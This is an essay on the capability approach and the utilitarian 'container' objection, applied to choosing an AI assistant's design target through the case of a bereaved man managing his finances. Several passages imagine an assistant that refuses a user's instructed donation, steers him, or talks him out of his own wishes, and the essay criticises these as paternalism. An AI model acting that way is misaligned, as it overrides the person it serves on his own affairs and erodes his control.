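# Capabilities rather than functionings as the aim of an AI assistant

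## What functionings and capabilities are

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going, first by what they can actually do and be, and only then by what they own or how satisfied they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the notion of capability in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. The approach has been used most widely in international development, where the United Nations Development Programme uses it as a broader alternative to national income per head.

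The capability approach distinguishes between what a person achieves and what they are able to achieve. Sen calls the achievements functionings and the opportunities capabilities. The two usually go together, so the difference is easy to overlook, but help can improve one without the other. An AI assistant, software that answers a person's questions, gives advice and carries out tasks for them, provides very general help. It can produce a good outcome for someone and leave them no more able than before to produce that outcome themselves, or to refuse it. Its designers therefore have to decide whether to aim for functionings or capabilities.

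### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished or running a household budget. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The word "real" excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. Nobody is stopping her, but she still lacks the capability to vote. Another woman may live beside the polling station and also lack that capability, because she risks violence if she goes in.

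In Sen's early writing, each person has a single capability, which is the whole range of lives within their reach. Most later authors, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, speak of many capabilities, one for each functioning, and call the whole range the capability set. On this later usage, the capability set contains all the combinations of functionings a person could achieve, of which they will live one. The combinations matter because checking each opportunity separately can miss conflicts between them. For example, a single parent on low pay may be able to take a job that feeds the family, or to stay at home and look after the children properly, but not both.

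Sen's best-known illustration compares two people who are starving to the same degree. One is a poor woman who has nothing to eat, and the other is a religious man who could eat but is fasting. They are equally undernourished, so they have the same functioning with respect to food. Their capabilities differ because only the man could eat if he chose to.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, added a more abstract case. Someone picks one of four available ways of living, and the other three then become unavailable. The person's daily life goes on as before, but Sen thought it "not absurd" to see some loss in their standard of living. He also granted that for judging living standards it is largely right to concentrate on functionings, and that the life a person actually chooses deserves special weight. So although Sen drew the distinction, he did not think that opportunities were all that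 mattered, and anyone who wants an assistant to aim at capabilities cannot rely on his authority alone.

Sen also noticed that the boundary between functionings and capabilities depends on how we describe what a person does. "Fasting" means going without food when food is available, so if we count fasting as a functioning, our account of what the man achieves includes the alternatives he had. Sen calls this a refined functioning. Robeyns points out that this approach appeals to researchers, who can observe achievements more easily than opportunities and would like to go on working with achievements. But to classify the man as fasting, somebody must first find out whether he really could have eaten, and that is a question about his capability.

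The number of options in a capability set is a poor measure of its value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* recounts Sen's example of eradicating malaria from a region. This does not increase the number of options, and the inhabitants lose the option of living in a malarial area. Their capability still grows, because the lives open to them are better.

### Why resources are not capabilities

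Sen's standard example for distinguishing what people have from what they can do is a bicycle. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) uses it to illustrate a sequence of four stages. The bicycle is a commodity. It has the characteristic of providing transport, which gives its owner the capability to move about in a way that would otherwise be impossible. Moving about may then give the owner some pleasure, which economists call utility.

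Sen argued that we should judge a person's standard of living by capability, rather than by the stages before and after it, ownership and pleasure. Owning a bicycle doesn't enable a person to get around if a disability prevents them from riding it. Pleasure depends on temperament, so a cheerful person who cannot get around at all may be delighted by every rainbow without having a high standard of living.

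Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them by source into personal, social and environmental factors. For a bicycle, personal factors include physical condition and having learned to ride as a child. Social factors include laws and customs, such as a custom that forbids women to cycle. Environmental factors include climate and the state of the roads. Two people with the same bicycle can therefore end up with very different amounts of mobility.

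A person's capabilities also depend on what other people own. Sen observed that where most families have cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car can be worse off in absolute terms than it would have been in a poorer society. It takes more resources to meet the same needs.

Money works in much the same way. Suppose a 61-year-old man, Tomas, recently lost his wife, who handled the money throughout their marriage. He has an income, some savings and a bank account, so in terms of resources he is comfortable. But he has never drawn up a budget, he doesn't know which bills are paid automatically and which he has to pay himself, and unopened envelopes are piling up. He asks an AI assistant for help.

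Tomas's savings are a resource, like the bicycle in Sen's example. Whether they give him the capability to run a household depends on personal factors, including his inexperience and, for now, his grief. It also depends on whether the bank's staff will take the time to explain things to a bereaved customer and whether he can still get to a branch. Sen's remark about cars plausibly applies too, since once most customers bank online, a man who cannot do so may find ordinary tasks harder than his father did. If Tomas came to accept the envelopes, he would be calmer but still unable to run a budget.

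### Skills and circumstances

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capabilities. Basic capabilities are the innate equipment from which more advanced capabilities must develop, such as a newborn's potential for language. Internal capabilities are developed skills and traits that make a person ready to do something. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions needed to use them. Robeyns illustrates the difference between internal and combined capabilities with the example of going for a walk. A woman who is fit and has learned to walk has the internal capability, but she lacks the combined capability if the law forbids her to leave the house without a male relative or if there is a hurricane outside.

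Nussbaum's best-known claim, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* sets out, is that a just society owes every citizen a threshold level of ten combined capabilities. These range from life and bodily health to control over one's environment.

Sen uses "basic capability" differently from Nussbaum, to mean the ability to reach a minimum level of crucial functionings such as nourishment, and his usage is more common in work on poverty. Robeyns objects that an internal capability is not yet a capability, since a skill without the chance to use it gives nobody a real opportunity. She would call it a skill or a character trait and keep "capability" for the combined kind. She seems right on the substance, and Nussbaum would presumably agree that the skill alone is not enough. Nussbaum's labels are still convenient, because they make it easy to ask which part of a capability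 is missing.

Tomas has the basic capability, since he is an adult of ordinary intelligence. Most of what he lacks is internal. He cannot read an investment statement, would probably not recognise a fraudulent letter, and has had no practice in saying no to a salesman. But outside conditions could also prevent him from using the money, whatever his skills. Suppose the savings were in his wife's name and the bank had frozen the account until the estate was settled. Tomas could then take an excellent course in household finance and still be unable to spend the money. An assistant that taught him budgeting would improve his skills, but that month he would need somebody to help with the bank's forms.

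A capability can also be described more or less precisely. Robeyns reports a distinction between general capabilities, such as being able to dress in a way that others consider appropriate, and specific ones, such as being able to wear a sari or a suit. For Tomas, running a household budget is general and operating one particular bank's app is specific. He will need some specific skill to pay anything at all. But if the app changes next year, what he learned about his own spending will still be useful, unlike what he learned about the app.

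### Well-being and agency, achievement and freedom

People often pursue goals other than their own good, unlike the people in the examples so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives up a promising career to work for global justice, in dangerous places and on an unsteady income. This person is worse off than they could have been but has done what they most wanted to do. Sen uses the term "agency" for the side of a person that sets and pursues goals, whatever those goals are. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he argued that well-being and agency are two perspectives on a person and that neither can be reduced to the other.

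Combining this distinction with the one between achieving something and being free to achieve it gives a grid of four cells. Pomona College's *The capabilities approach*, a set of course notes, reproduces the grid from a 1993 essay by Sen. The examples below come from Tomas's life, with the added detail that he is thinking of giving part of his savings to the hospice that nursed his wife.

| | Well-being | Agency |
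|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | *Well-being achievement*: how well his own life is in fact going. The house is warm and he has no debts. | *Agency achievement*: how far he has realised his goals, whether or not they benefit him. The hospice has the money. |
| **Freedom** | *Well-being freedom*: the good lives open to him, including those he does not choose. He could retire early, or keep working and travel. | *Agency freedom*: his real opportunity to pursue the goals he has. He could make the gift if he decided to. |

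In this scheme, functionings measure well-being achievement and capabilities measure well-being freedom. The gift shows what a designer could miss by looking only at the well-being column. It leaves Tomas with less money in reserve, so an assistant concerned only with his financial security would count it as a loss, and one concerned only with his future comfort would have a reason to discourage it.

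Sen also distinguished between helping others out of sympathy, where relieving their distress makes the helper feel better too, and helping out of commitment, where the helper acts even though he gains nothing on balance. Tomas's gift may raise his own well-being after all if he gives out of sympathy, but not if he gives out of commitment. The bank transfer is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell his motive from it.

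Choosing between achievement and freedom therefore leaves open whether the goals are Tomas's own or somebody's idea of what is good for him. An assistant could aim at well-being achievement by keeping Tomas solvent, or at agency achievement by making sure the hospice gets its money. The definition of a capability target that follows refers to what a person can do and be, and Tomas can be a donor, so it seems natural to include agency freedom. A designer who uses "capability" in the strict sense of well-being freedom will have to add agency freedom separately.

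### What it means for an assistant to have a target

An assistant's target is what its designers train it towards and judge it by, so an assistant can have a target without wanting anything. In training, the designers score its behaviour and adjust the software so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Afterwards, they use the target as the standard for deciding whether the assistant has done its job.

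Designers who target functionings aim to bring about good outcomes for the user, while those who target capabilities aim to widen and secure what the user can do and be. For Tomas, the functioning target is met when his bills are paid on time and his savings are sensibly invested. The capability target requires that he can manage his money himself, or hand it over to the assistant and take it back when he likes.

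Under the capability target, Tomas does not have to learn bookkeeping. If he would rather spend his evenings in the garden, he can delegate everything. Like the man who fasts, he is then doing without something he could have. But he must have a real opportunity to "take it back". He needs to know which accounts exist, be able to get into them and stop a payment, and understand enough of what the assistant has been doing to carry on from there or pass the work to his daughter or an accountant. If these conditions aren't met, he is closer to the woman who starves, even if his investments are doing well.

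Tomas's bank statements could be the same whether or not he was able to take over paying his bills from the assistant tomorrow. This makes it harder to judge an assistant by capabilities than by functionings. Designers can assess functionings by looking at late fees, interest and the balance after six months. To assess capabilities, they need to know about things that may never happen, such as whether Tomas could have paid the gas bill himself in March and whether he would have noticed if the assistant had paid it twice.

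Abilities that Tomas has only with the assistant's help are harder to classify. Suppose he can ask whether he can afford a new boiler, get a sound answer, and have the payment made within a minute. He can then manage his money, in the sense that he decides and his decision is carried out. In Nussbaum's terms this is a combined capability rather than an internal one, because the skill is in the software, which is one of his external conditions. It still counts as a capability, but he loses it if the subscription lapses, the company withdraws the product, or he is in hospital without his phone.

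Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, whose work Robeyns discusses, argue that for disadvantaged people it matters whether a functioning is secure, and that the risk of losing it makes their situation worse even if they never lose it. Robeyns suggests treating capabilities similarly, as more or less robust depending on how likely a person is to succeed if they try. For decades, Tomas's household bills were paid on time, but this depended on his wife. If an assistant quietly takes over her role, the bills will be paid on time again, but he will depend on the assistant as he did on her.

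Designers need not always prefer the internal kind. Every combined capability depends on something outside the person, and Tomas would still need a bank even if he had mastered his finances. Skills also fade, and at 80 he may be better off relying on a dependable assistant than on his own memory. The distinction is useful mainly for finding where a capability could fail. Designers who aim for capabilities would want to know what Tomas can do with the assistant and what he could do on a day when it did not respond. Designers who aim for functionings have a reason to check the latter only if they expect such days to be frequent enough to make him miss bills.

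## The objection that maximizing welfare treats people as containers

An assistant that aims at functionings has to compare outcomes as different as a warm house, a paid bill and a gift to a hospice. An obvious method is to predict how much each would add to the user's well-being and choose whatever makes the total largest. The assistant would then apply to one person the principle that utilitarians apply to everybody. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, or welfare, overall, counting each person's equally. Its critics have long made the container objection, that anyone who maximizes welfare values people only as places where welfare occurs, as a dairy values bottles for the milk they hold. If the objection is sound, designers have a reason to avoid a welfare target even when the assistant's predictions are right.

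### Lines, petrol tanks, cups and receptacles

The best-known version comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) describes what he took to be the most natural route to utilitarianism. A person can sensibly accept losses now for larger gains later, and the utilitarian extends this reasoning from a single life to a whole society. To do so, he imagines an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, weighs them by intensity and combines them into one system. The spectator is then like a businessman deciding which goods to produce. Individuals become "so many different lines" along which he assigns rights and duties and distributes the means of satisfaction. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He separately objected that this procedure fails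 to base justice on what people would consent to.

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) described utilitarianism as a way of discarding information and divided it into three parts. Welfarism, in their sense of the word, is the view that a situation should be judged only by how much utility each person has in it, which reduces a society of a thousand people to a list of a thousand numbers. Sum-ranking adds the numbers, and the total doesn't show who had which. Consequentialism judges actions by the situations they lead to, so who did what to whom makes no difference if the sum is the same. Persons are then only the "locations of their respective utilities", and count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

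Sen and Williams objected that a utilitarian counts people's plans and attachments only because these affect how satisfied people are, and so neglects people's autonomy and the importance of their own actions.

The philosopher Tom Regan (1985) offered a simpler image in *The Case for Animal Rights*, comparing the individual, as utilitarians see her, to a cup that holds sweet or bitter liquids. The liquids, which are our feelings of satisfaction and frustration, have value, but the cup has none. To illustrate the danger, he imagined an Aunt Bea who is old, rich and bad-tempered but would rather go on living. Her heir could have her killed without much risk and give a large sum to a children's hospital. Regan argued that if enough joy came of it, utilitarians would have to call the killing a duty. He proposed instead that all individuals have equal inherent value, which does not depend on their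 usefulness to others.

Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, also used the image. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) discussed whether a farmer who kills a contented animal makes up for it by breeding another. On the "total" view, which counts the welfare of beings who would not otherwise exist, sentient beings are like receptacles, and breaking one does not matter if its contents can go into another. Singer warned readers not to take the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a conscious being. He also thought the image does not fit self-aware beings if satisfying preferences is what counts. They have wishes about their own future, and the birth of somebody else does not make up for frustrating those wishes.

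### Four complaints under one name

Even specialists have run these ideas together. Chappell (2010), in *desiring each good*, a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, used the word "receptacle" for the worry that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. A reader had understood it as the worry that they value experiences rather than people, and Chappell conceded in the comments that he should perhaps have avoided the word. Both worries are real, and there are two more:

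- The person's interests are incidental. The utilitarian wants more welfare in the world, and it is a side effect that the welfare is good for whoever has it.
- People are interchangeable. One person's welfare can take the place of another's, and if the total stays the same there is nothing to regret.
- The person is passive. He features only as a site where good things happen, so it makes no difference whether he brings them about or merely receives them.
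- Others overrule the person. They may set aside what he decides about his own life whenever that would produce more welfare.

Regan's cup is mainly about incidental interests, and Singer's receptacles are about interchangeability. Rawls's spectator also makes people interchangeable, but Rawls's remark about consent concerns overruling them. Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, a Japanese study of Rawls's criticism, reads him as also objecting to passivity, because utilitarians picture people as equal containers that wait for the spectator to hand out satisfactions. Common-sense morality, by contrast, gives each person a right to ask for reasons they can accept from their own standpoint.

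Regan's complaint cannot depend on anyone's right to decide for themselves, because he applied it to creatures that make no moral decisions. In the preface to his book of the same title as the essay, he extended respect to many animals, unlike Kant, who limited it to moral agents.

Aunt Bea's welfare is treated as interchangeable with other people's, but she is also overruled. The children's gains offset her loss, and she refuses to hand over her money and does not want to die. Regan blamed the practice of adding up different people's satisfactions. But if her heir took the money against her will and spent all of it on making her happier, nobody would be trading her welfare for anyone else's, and most people would still think he had treated her badly.

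Being passive is also different from being overruled. If Tomas, the widower with the unopened envelopes, told his assistant to deal with everything and never mention money again, he would be passive, but nobody would have overruled him. If the assistant instead made him learn bookkeeping against his wishes because it would do him good, he would be active but overruled. An assistant that aimed at capabilities could therefore make the mistake of overruling him too.

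### Welfare that is good for someone

In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Chappell defends utilitarianism against the charges of incidental interests and interchangeability. He concedes that each charge applies to some versions of the theory, but argues that the best version avoids both.

To illustrate the charge that utilitarians treat people's interests as incidental, Chappell imagines a utilitarian who finds Bob in agony. Her goal is to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and she reasons that relieving this pain would serve it. She doesn't consider Bob's interests. Chappell calls this view utility fundamentalism and agrees with the critics that it is perverse. But a utilitarian can instead hold that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it, and that suffering is bad because it is bad for the sufferer. On this view, which Chappell calls welfarism, the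 reason to help Bob is that it benefits him. Sen and Williams used the word in a weaker sense, for a limit on the information that counts, whereas Chappell uses it for an explanation of why welfare matters.

Both views would normally lead to the same action, so Chappell describes a case in which they would not. Suppose each utilitarian came to believe, however strangely, that a certain pain was good for Bob in itself. The welfarist would no longer see the pain itself as a reason to relieve it. The utility fundamentalist would still try to relieve it, because Bob's good was never part of her goal.

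Chappell cites an earlier reply to Regan by Wilson (2006). *Respect of Utilitarianism* argued that Regan had misunderstood both hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and the nature of intrinsic value. Pleasures are states of individuals, so a person who values a pleasure also values the individual. This is a fair point against picturing pleasure as a liquid that can be poured from cup to cup, and it agrees with Singer's warning about the metaphor. But it seems incomplete as an answer to Regan. A shine is a state of a table, yet a dealer may value the shine and care about the table only as something that can be shiny. Whether valuing a state involves valuing its owner depends on why the state matters. Welfarism gives the reason that Wilson's reply lacks, since it holds that a pleasure matters because it is good for the individual who feels it.

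Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, doubts that this is enough. He argues that what is good for a person can differ from what makes the world better. Adding a happy person raises total welfare, but he thinks it is not better for anyone, because existing cannot be compared with never having existed. A utilitarian who wants to add the person must therefore care about the good of the world. Bader quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that such thinkers deplore a situation "where some happiness lacks a person". In Bader's view, even theorists who recognise what is good for people treat them as containers if they value that good only for what it contributes to the world. He compares this to appreciating a beautiful painting for its price.

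The version of utilitarianism that survives Bader's criticism counts what is good for people, for their sake, and compares only outcomes with the same number of people. This helps the designers of an assistant more than it helps utilitarians in general, because the assistant serves people who already exist, such as Tomas, and isn't asked to decide how many people there should be. Its designers can aim directly at what is good for Tomas.

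### The two poison victims

Someone who helps people for their own sakes might still regard them as interchangeable. Chappell's example is Connie, a consequentialist with two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves. When she realises this, she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens.

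Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake, and he explains it by looking at what makes money replaceable. We value a banknote only for what it brings us, and another note would bring it just as well. If Connie treats people this way, she values neither of them in particular, only the total welfare to which each contributes. The same attitude is harmless towards some things. Chappell would not mind whether he had a massage for his left foot or his right, because he just wants pleasure of a certain kind. Choosing between a great painting and an equally great sculpture is different, because each has a value of its own.

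Connie should not favour one victim, since that would slight the other. According to Chappell, she should feel ambivalent. An ambivalent person is torn between two equally strong reasons, one for each victim, whereas an indifferent person has nothing to choose between.

Chappell turns this into a claim about what has value. He rejects token-monistic utilitarianism, on which only the sum of welfare is good for its own sake. On token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate good of the same type and weight. A utilitarian who accepts this will still make trade-offs, and may let one person bear a loss so that another can gain more. But the gain does not cancel the loss, which she has reason to regret for that person's sake. She would have nothing to regret if she spent five dollars to earn ten. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, compare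 her to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others, and who may be right to do so but will still miss the painting.

One difficulty is that nobody can have a separate concern for each person they have never heard of. Chappell replies that a general concern for strangers can stand in for the particular concerns we would form if we got to know them. That seems reasonable, and any moral theory would need something like it.

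I expect most readers to agree that the torn Connie has a better attitude than the indifferent one. But both save one victim and leave the other, and both might toss a coin to decide. Chappell acknowledges this. He defends how a utilitarian can think about people and leaves aside whether utilitarianism recommends the right actions. This limits what designers can take from him, because an assistant can have a target without having feelings, so one built by token-pluralists might behave exactly like one built by token-monists.

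### One user

Suppose Tomas's assistant maximizes his predicted well-being. It uses his messages and bank records to estimate how well his life would go under each course of action, then takes the one with the highest estimate.

Whether Tomas's interests are incidental depends on what the estimate measures. If the designers use a mood score, they have built something close to a utility fundamentalist. Tomas may want to spend an evening going through his wife's papers, knowing that it will upset him but believing that it will be good for him. An assistant with a fixed target of good moods would steer him towards watching television instead. Designers who accepted Chappell's welfarism would treat the mood score as evidence of how Tomas was doing and correct it where it didn't match his good. Welfarism therefore answers the charge that his interests are incidental, provided that the designers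 act on it when they choose their measure.

Interchangeability hardly arises here, because no one else's gain could take the place of Tomas's loss. If he gives up a holiday to repair the roof, he is the one who stays dry. On what Chappell and Meissner describe as the standard reading of Rawls's complaint, the trouble with sacrificing one person for another is that the first gets nothing in return, but Tomas does get something. Rawls allowed a person to balance losses against gains within one life, and Chappell leaves open whether a person's interests at different times are interchangeable.

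A related problem is that one desire can be replaced with another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked Singer why, if other people's preferences can outweigh mine, new preferences created for the purpose could not outweigh them too. Singer answered that it is good to satisfy a preference someone already has, but neither good nor bad in itself to create one and then satisfy it. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. An assistant could gradually talk Tomas out of wanting to understand his finances and into wanting never to think about them, a desire that is much easier to satisfy. Singer's reply gives designers a reason not to count this as an improvement, which they would lack if they counted contentment alone.

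In his contribution to Sen and Williams's volume, Rawls used the term "bare persons" for people who could not object to this treatment. They have no settled view of a good life and will give up any conviction, attachment or loyalty if doing so seems likely to bring greater satisfaction overall. A bare person in Tomas's position would drop the wish to give money to the hospice that nursed his wife if dropping it would bring more satisfaction. Tomas is not a bare person, so an assistant that treats his wish as adjustable misunderstands him.

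### Who pays the bill and who decides

The objection that maximizing welfare treats people as passive still applies when an assistant serves only one user. Sum-ranking has no effect when only one person's well-being is counted, but the other two parts of utilitarianism that Sen and Williams identify, welfarism and consequentialism, still leave out information about Tomas. If only the resulting level of well-being matters, it makes no difference in itself whether he or the assistant paid the gas bill.

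Chappell does not discuss this charge in *Value Receptacles*, but one of his minor arguments suggests a reply. A simple utilitarian might see no loss when someone dies in their prime if a slightly happier person takes their place. Chappell answers that it is bad in itself to cut short a person's important life plans, the goals and values that make up their own view of a good life. A utilitarian can add this to their theory of value and still maximize value. Similarly, designers could decide that running his own household is part of what is good for Tomas and have the assistant count it. The assistant would then have a reason to leave some of the bills to him.

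This reply answers much of the complaint and would make for a better assistant, but it still treats Tomas's activity as one more good thing to arrange for him. He would be doing his accounts because the assistant had calculated that they were good for him, and it would take them away again if the calculation changed. People do weigh independence against comfort, and Tomas may sensibly prefer to be in the garden, but it seems objectionable for somebody else to do the weighing for him.

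So the complaint is again about overruling people's choices. Suppose Tomas tells the assistant to send part of his savings to the hospice, and it does not make the transfer because it correctly predicts that he would be worse off. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with a person, or withholding something from them, against their will and for their own good.

Neither of Chappell's main replies helps Tomas here. The assistant withheld the money because that was good for Tomas, as welfarism requires. It valued his welfare separately, as token-pluralism requires, and valued nothing else. *Wronging for utilitarians* (Chappell 2015) explains how a utilitarian can say that an act wrongs a particular person by giving their interests too little weight and so harming them without justification. But the assistant gave all the weight to Tomas's interests. It is hard to see what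 he could complain about on this account, yet he can obviously complain that it was his money and he had decided what to do with it.

Chappell would probably say that this begs the question. In *Value Receptacles* he sets aside as trivial any version of the objection that simply assumes a right not to be sacrificed for the greater good. *The Mere Means Objection* (Chappell 2023) makes a similar point about followers of Kant, who often hold that respect for people depends on their actual or possible consent, while utilitarians think it consists in counting everyone's interests equally. Each side can accuse the other of failing to respect people, and Chappell says neither accusation gives the other side an independent reason to change its mind.

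He is right that the critic owes an argument, and Rawls's account of prudence contains the beginnings of one. Trading a loss now for a gain later within one life is reasonable partly because both belong to the same person, and this is equally true when the assistant makes the trade. But in Rawls's description, the person who bears the loss also decides to accept it. Chappell and Meissner's example of prudence is a visit to the dentist, which is unpleasant and worth it. If somebody drags an unwilling adult to the dentist, his teeth benefit just as much, but we would no longer call the visit prudence on his part. A utilitarian may still think the dragging is justified, but cannot defend it merely by pointing out that the gain and the loss fall within one life.

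A utilitarian could also give practical reasons for letting Tomas decide. Chappell notes that utilitarians tend to favour respecting rights in practice, because societies that respect them usually promote well-being better. Tomas knows things about himself that are not in his bank records, and he would soon stop using an assistant that ignored his instructions. These are good reasons for the assistant to do as he asks, and they may nearly always be enough while its predictions are as limited as today's. But they depend partly on the assistant making mistakes, so as its predictions improved, it would have less reason to send the money to the hospice, even though the money would still be his.

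## Whether aiming at capabilities answers the objection

Suppose the designers of Tomas's assistant stop trying to make his life go as well as possible and aim instead to widen and secure what he can do and be. The assistant then seems to have no reason to hold back his gift to the hospice, because blocking it would take away one of the things he can do. If this holds generally, an assistant that aims at capabilities never treats people as containers.

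### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Others can fill a container without the container doing anything.
2. Others can produce a good outcome for a person in the same way.
3. Others can offer a person an option, but only the person can take it.
4. An assistant that aims at capabilities has therefore done its job once the option is secure, and must leave the last act to the person.
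5. So it does not treat the person as a container.

For example, a nurse can feed an unconscious patient through a tube, but she can only offer food to a man who is fasting, unless she uses force.

Others can produce some functionings for a person, but not all. The assistant can keep Tomas's house warm and pay his bills while he sleeps. But the functioning of running a household budget requires Tomas to do it himself. An assistant that aimed at this functioning would have to get him to act, perhaps by teaching him, nagging him or refusing to pay the bills itself. So aiming at functionings does not always leave people passive. When a functioning requires a person to act, the danger is that the assistant will push them into it.

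The argument that offering an option means leaving the last act to the person is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the assistant stops once it has secured the option. Designers who tell the assistant to give Tomas as much capability as possible have not told it to stop at any point.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would address only two of the four charges in the container objection, namely that the maximizer makes people passive and that it overrules them. It would not show that the assistant helps Tomas for his own sake. Like Chappell's utility fundamentalist, who just wants more pleasure in the world, a designer could want more open options in the world and care about Tomas only as somebody who can have them. To avoid this, the designer has to want the options because they are good for Tomas or because he has a claim to them. A utilitarian can likewise want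 Tomas's welfare for his sake. A capability target therefore does no better than a well-designed welfare target on the charge that a person's interests are incidental.

### A container of options

A maximizer that used to maximize Tomas's welfare could maximize his options instead, and it would still be treating him as a container for whatever it maximizes. It might open accounts for him at six banks, collect quotes from twenty insurers and keep all his contracts cancellable at a month's notice.

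Part of the answer is that this assistant is wrong about what makes a capability set valuable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than the option to vote. But designers could correct this by weighting each option and having the assistant maximize the weighted total. If the total would rise when Tomas lost the chance to give to the hospice but gained the chance to retire early and see Norway, the assistant would favor that trade. It would be treating the gift as replaceable by anything of equal weight, much as Chappell's Connie treated the two poison victims.

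Sen's view of how to compare lives makes such totals harder to obtain. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen argued that once we know which functionings matter, we can say that one life is better than another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. This ranking is only partial, because it cannot settle cases where one thing improves and another gets worse. We need weights to settle more of these cases, and Sen recommended ranges over exact numbers. In the encyclopedia's example, people disagree about whether a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth of a unit of health. They can still agree that one unit of literacy with two of health is better than two of literacy with one of health.

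If the assistant ranked option sets in this way, it could not call the swap an improvement until someone said how much the hospice mattered compared with Norway. Sen distinguished between a person's own valuations and standards widely shared in a society, and thought the right choice depends on the purpose. Shared standards suit a study of poverty, but for an assistant that serves one man, his own valuations are the natural choice. Tomas may think no holiday could make up for the gift.

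This answers the crudest version of the objection, because an assistant that gives Tomas more of the abilities he himself wants is not treating him merely as a container for options. But the objection still applies when the assistant's provider compares him with other users. According to the encyclopedia, Sen pointed out that a society which maximized total welfare would move resources away from sick and disabled people, towards those who get more welfare out of each dollar. A company that wanted to create the most capability for its money would likewise concentrate on quick learners with helpful banks, rather than on Tomas, who is grieving and has never drawn up a budget.

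Nussbaum's theory rules this out with two principles about how to treat people, which apply whatever we measure. The first is to treat each person as an end. Some scholars regard this as essential to every capability theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second is that everyone is entitled to a threshold level of each central capability. In words that Robeyns quotes, these capabilities "may not be infringed upon to pursue other types of social advantage". A surplus of one also cannot make up for a shortage of another. Nussbaum had governments in mind, but a company that adopted the same rule would owe Tomas a decent minimum of help even if the money would benefit somebody else more.

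So capability theorists can answer the charge that they treat people as interchangeable, at least up to the threshold. Nussbaum deliberately leaves open what justice requires above it. But the answer relies on each person's entitlement to a minimum, which would work equally well for other goods. A welfare theorist could also insist on a minimum for each person, and Chappell's utilitarian already values each person's welfare separately. Designers who only replaced welfare with capability in the sum they maximize would still face the charge.

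### When a set is worth only its best option

To compare capability sets, designers need a way to value them. One simple method, which Sen called elementary evaluation, values a whole set by the value of a single member, usually the best one or the one the person chooses. Under this method, aiming at capabilities is almost indistinguishable from aiming at functionings.

Let S be the set of arrangements open to Tomas, and let v(x) be how good arrangement x would be for him. The two versions are:

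- **Best option:** V(S) = the highest v(x) of any arrangement x in S.
- **Chosen option:** V(S) = v(c), where c is the arrangement he chooses from S.

Suppose that Tomas keeping his own accounts is worth 5, sharing the work with the assistant is worth 8, and handing everything over is worth 7. If we value a set of options by its best member, this set is worth 8. It is still worth 8 if the assistant removes the other two options, so nothing seems to have been lost. Tomas still has to accept the shared arrangement himself, but his acceptance is only a formality if he has no other option.

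If designers instead value the set by the option Tomas chooses, and he decides to hand everything over, the set is worth 7. The better arrangement is already available, so the assistant can raise the value only by getting him to choose it. It therefore has the same reason to steer him that an assistant aiming at functionings would have.

Sen rejected the method for anyone who thinks that freedom matters. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Capability and Freedom* (2001), quotes Sen's remark that in standard consumer theory there is "no real loss" when every option except the best disappears. Pettit argues that a person is free to choose between A and B only if she would get A if she preferred A, and B if she preferred B. If it were enough to get what she in fact prefers, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. When sharing the accounts is the only arrangement left,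 Tomas gets what he wants only because he happens to want to share them.

Another response uses Sen's idea of a refined functioning, which describes an achievement together with the alternatives that were available. Sharing the accounts when he could have kept them himself is then a different achievement from sharing them because he had no choice. Suppose the first is worth 8 and the second 6. When the assistant removes the alternatives, the value of the best option drops from 8 to 6, so the loss appears even in elementary evaluation.

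This repair works, but it makes the goodness of an outcome depend partly on freedom. Designers who prefer to keep the two separate must give some value to options that Tomas does not take, though they need not value them all equally. The chance to take his accounts back matters a good deal even if he never uses it, while the chance to move them to a sixth bank hardly matters.

### Benefits that need no effort

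The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* criticised both Rawls and Sen, objected that Sen's language of capability suggests an "athletic" person, who flourishes only by actively choosing and achieving things. According to Pettit, Cohen's complaint was that this "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". Many good things come to us without our doing anything. Food nourishes a baby who has exercised no ability to obtain it. If Tomas's daughter left meals on his doorstep in the weeks after the funeral, they did him good whether or not he could have cooked.

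The complaint raises a difficulty for the argument from containers and options, which depends on the person performing the last act. If Tomas avoids being a container only by performing that act himself, then he is a container whenever somebody looks after him.

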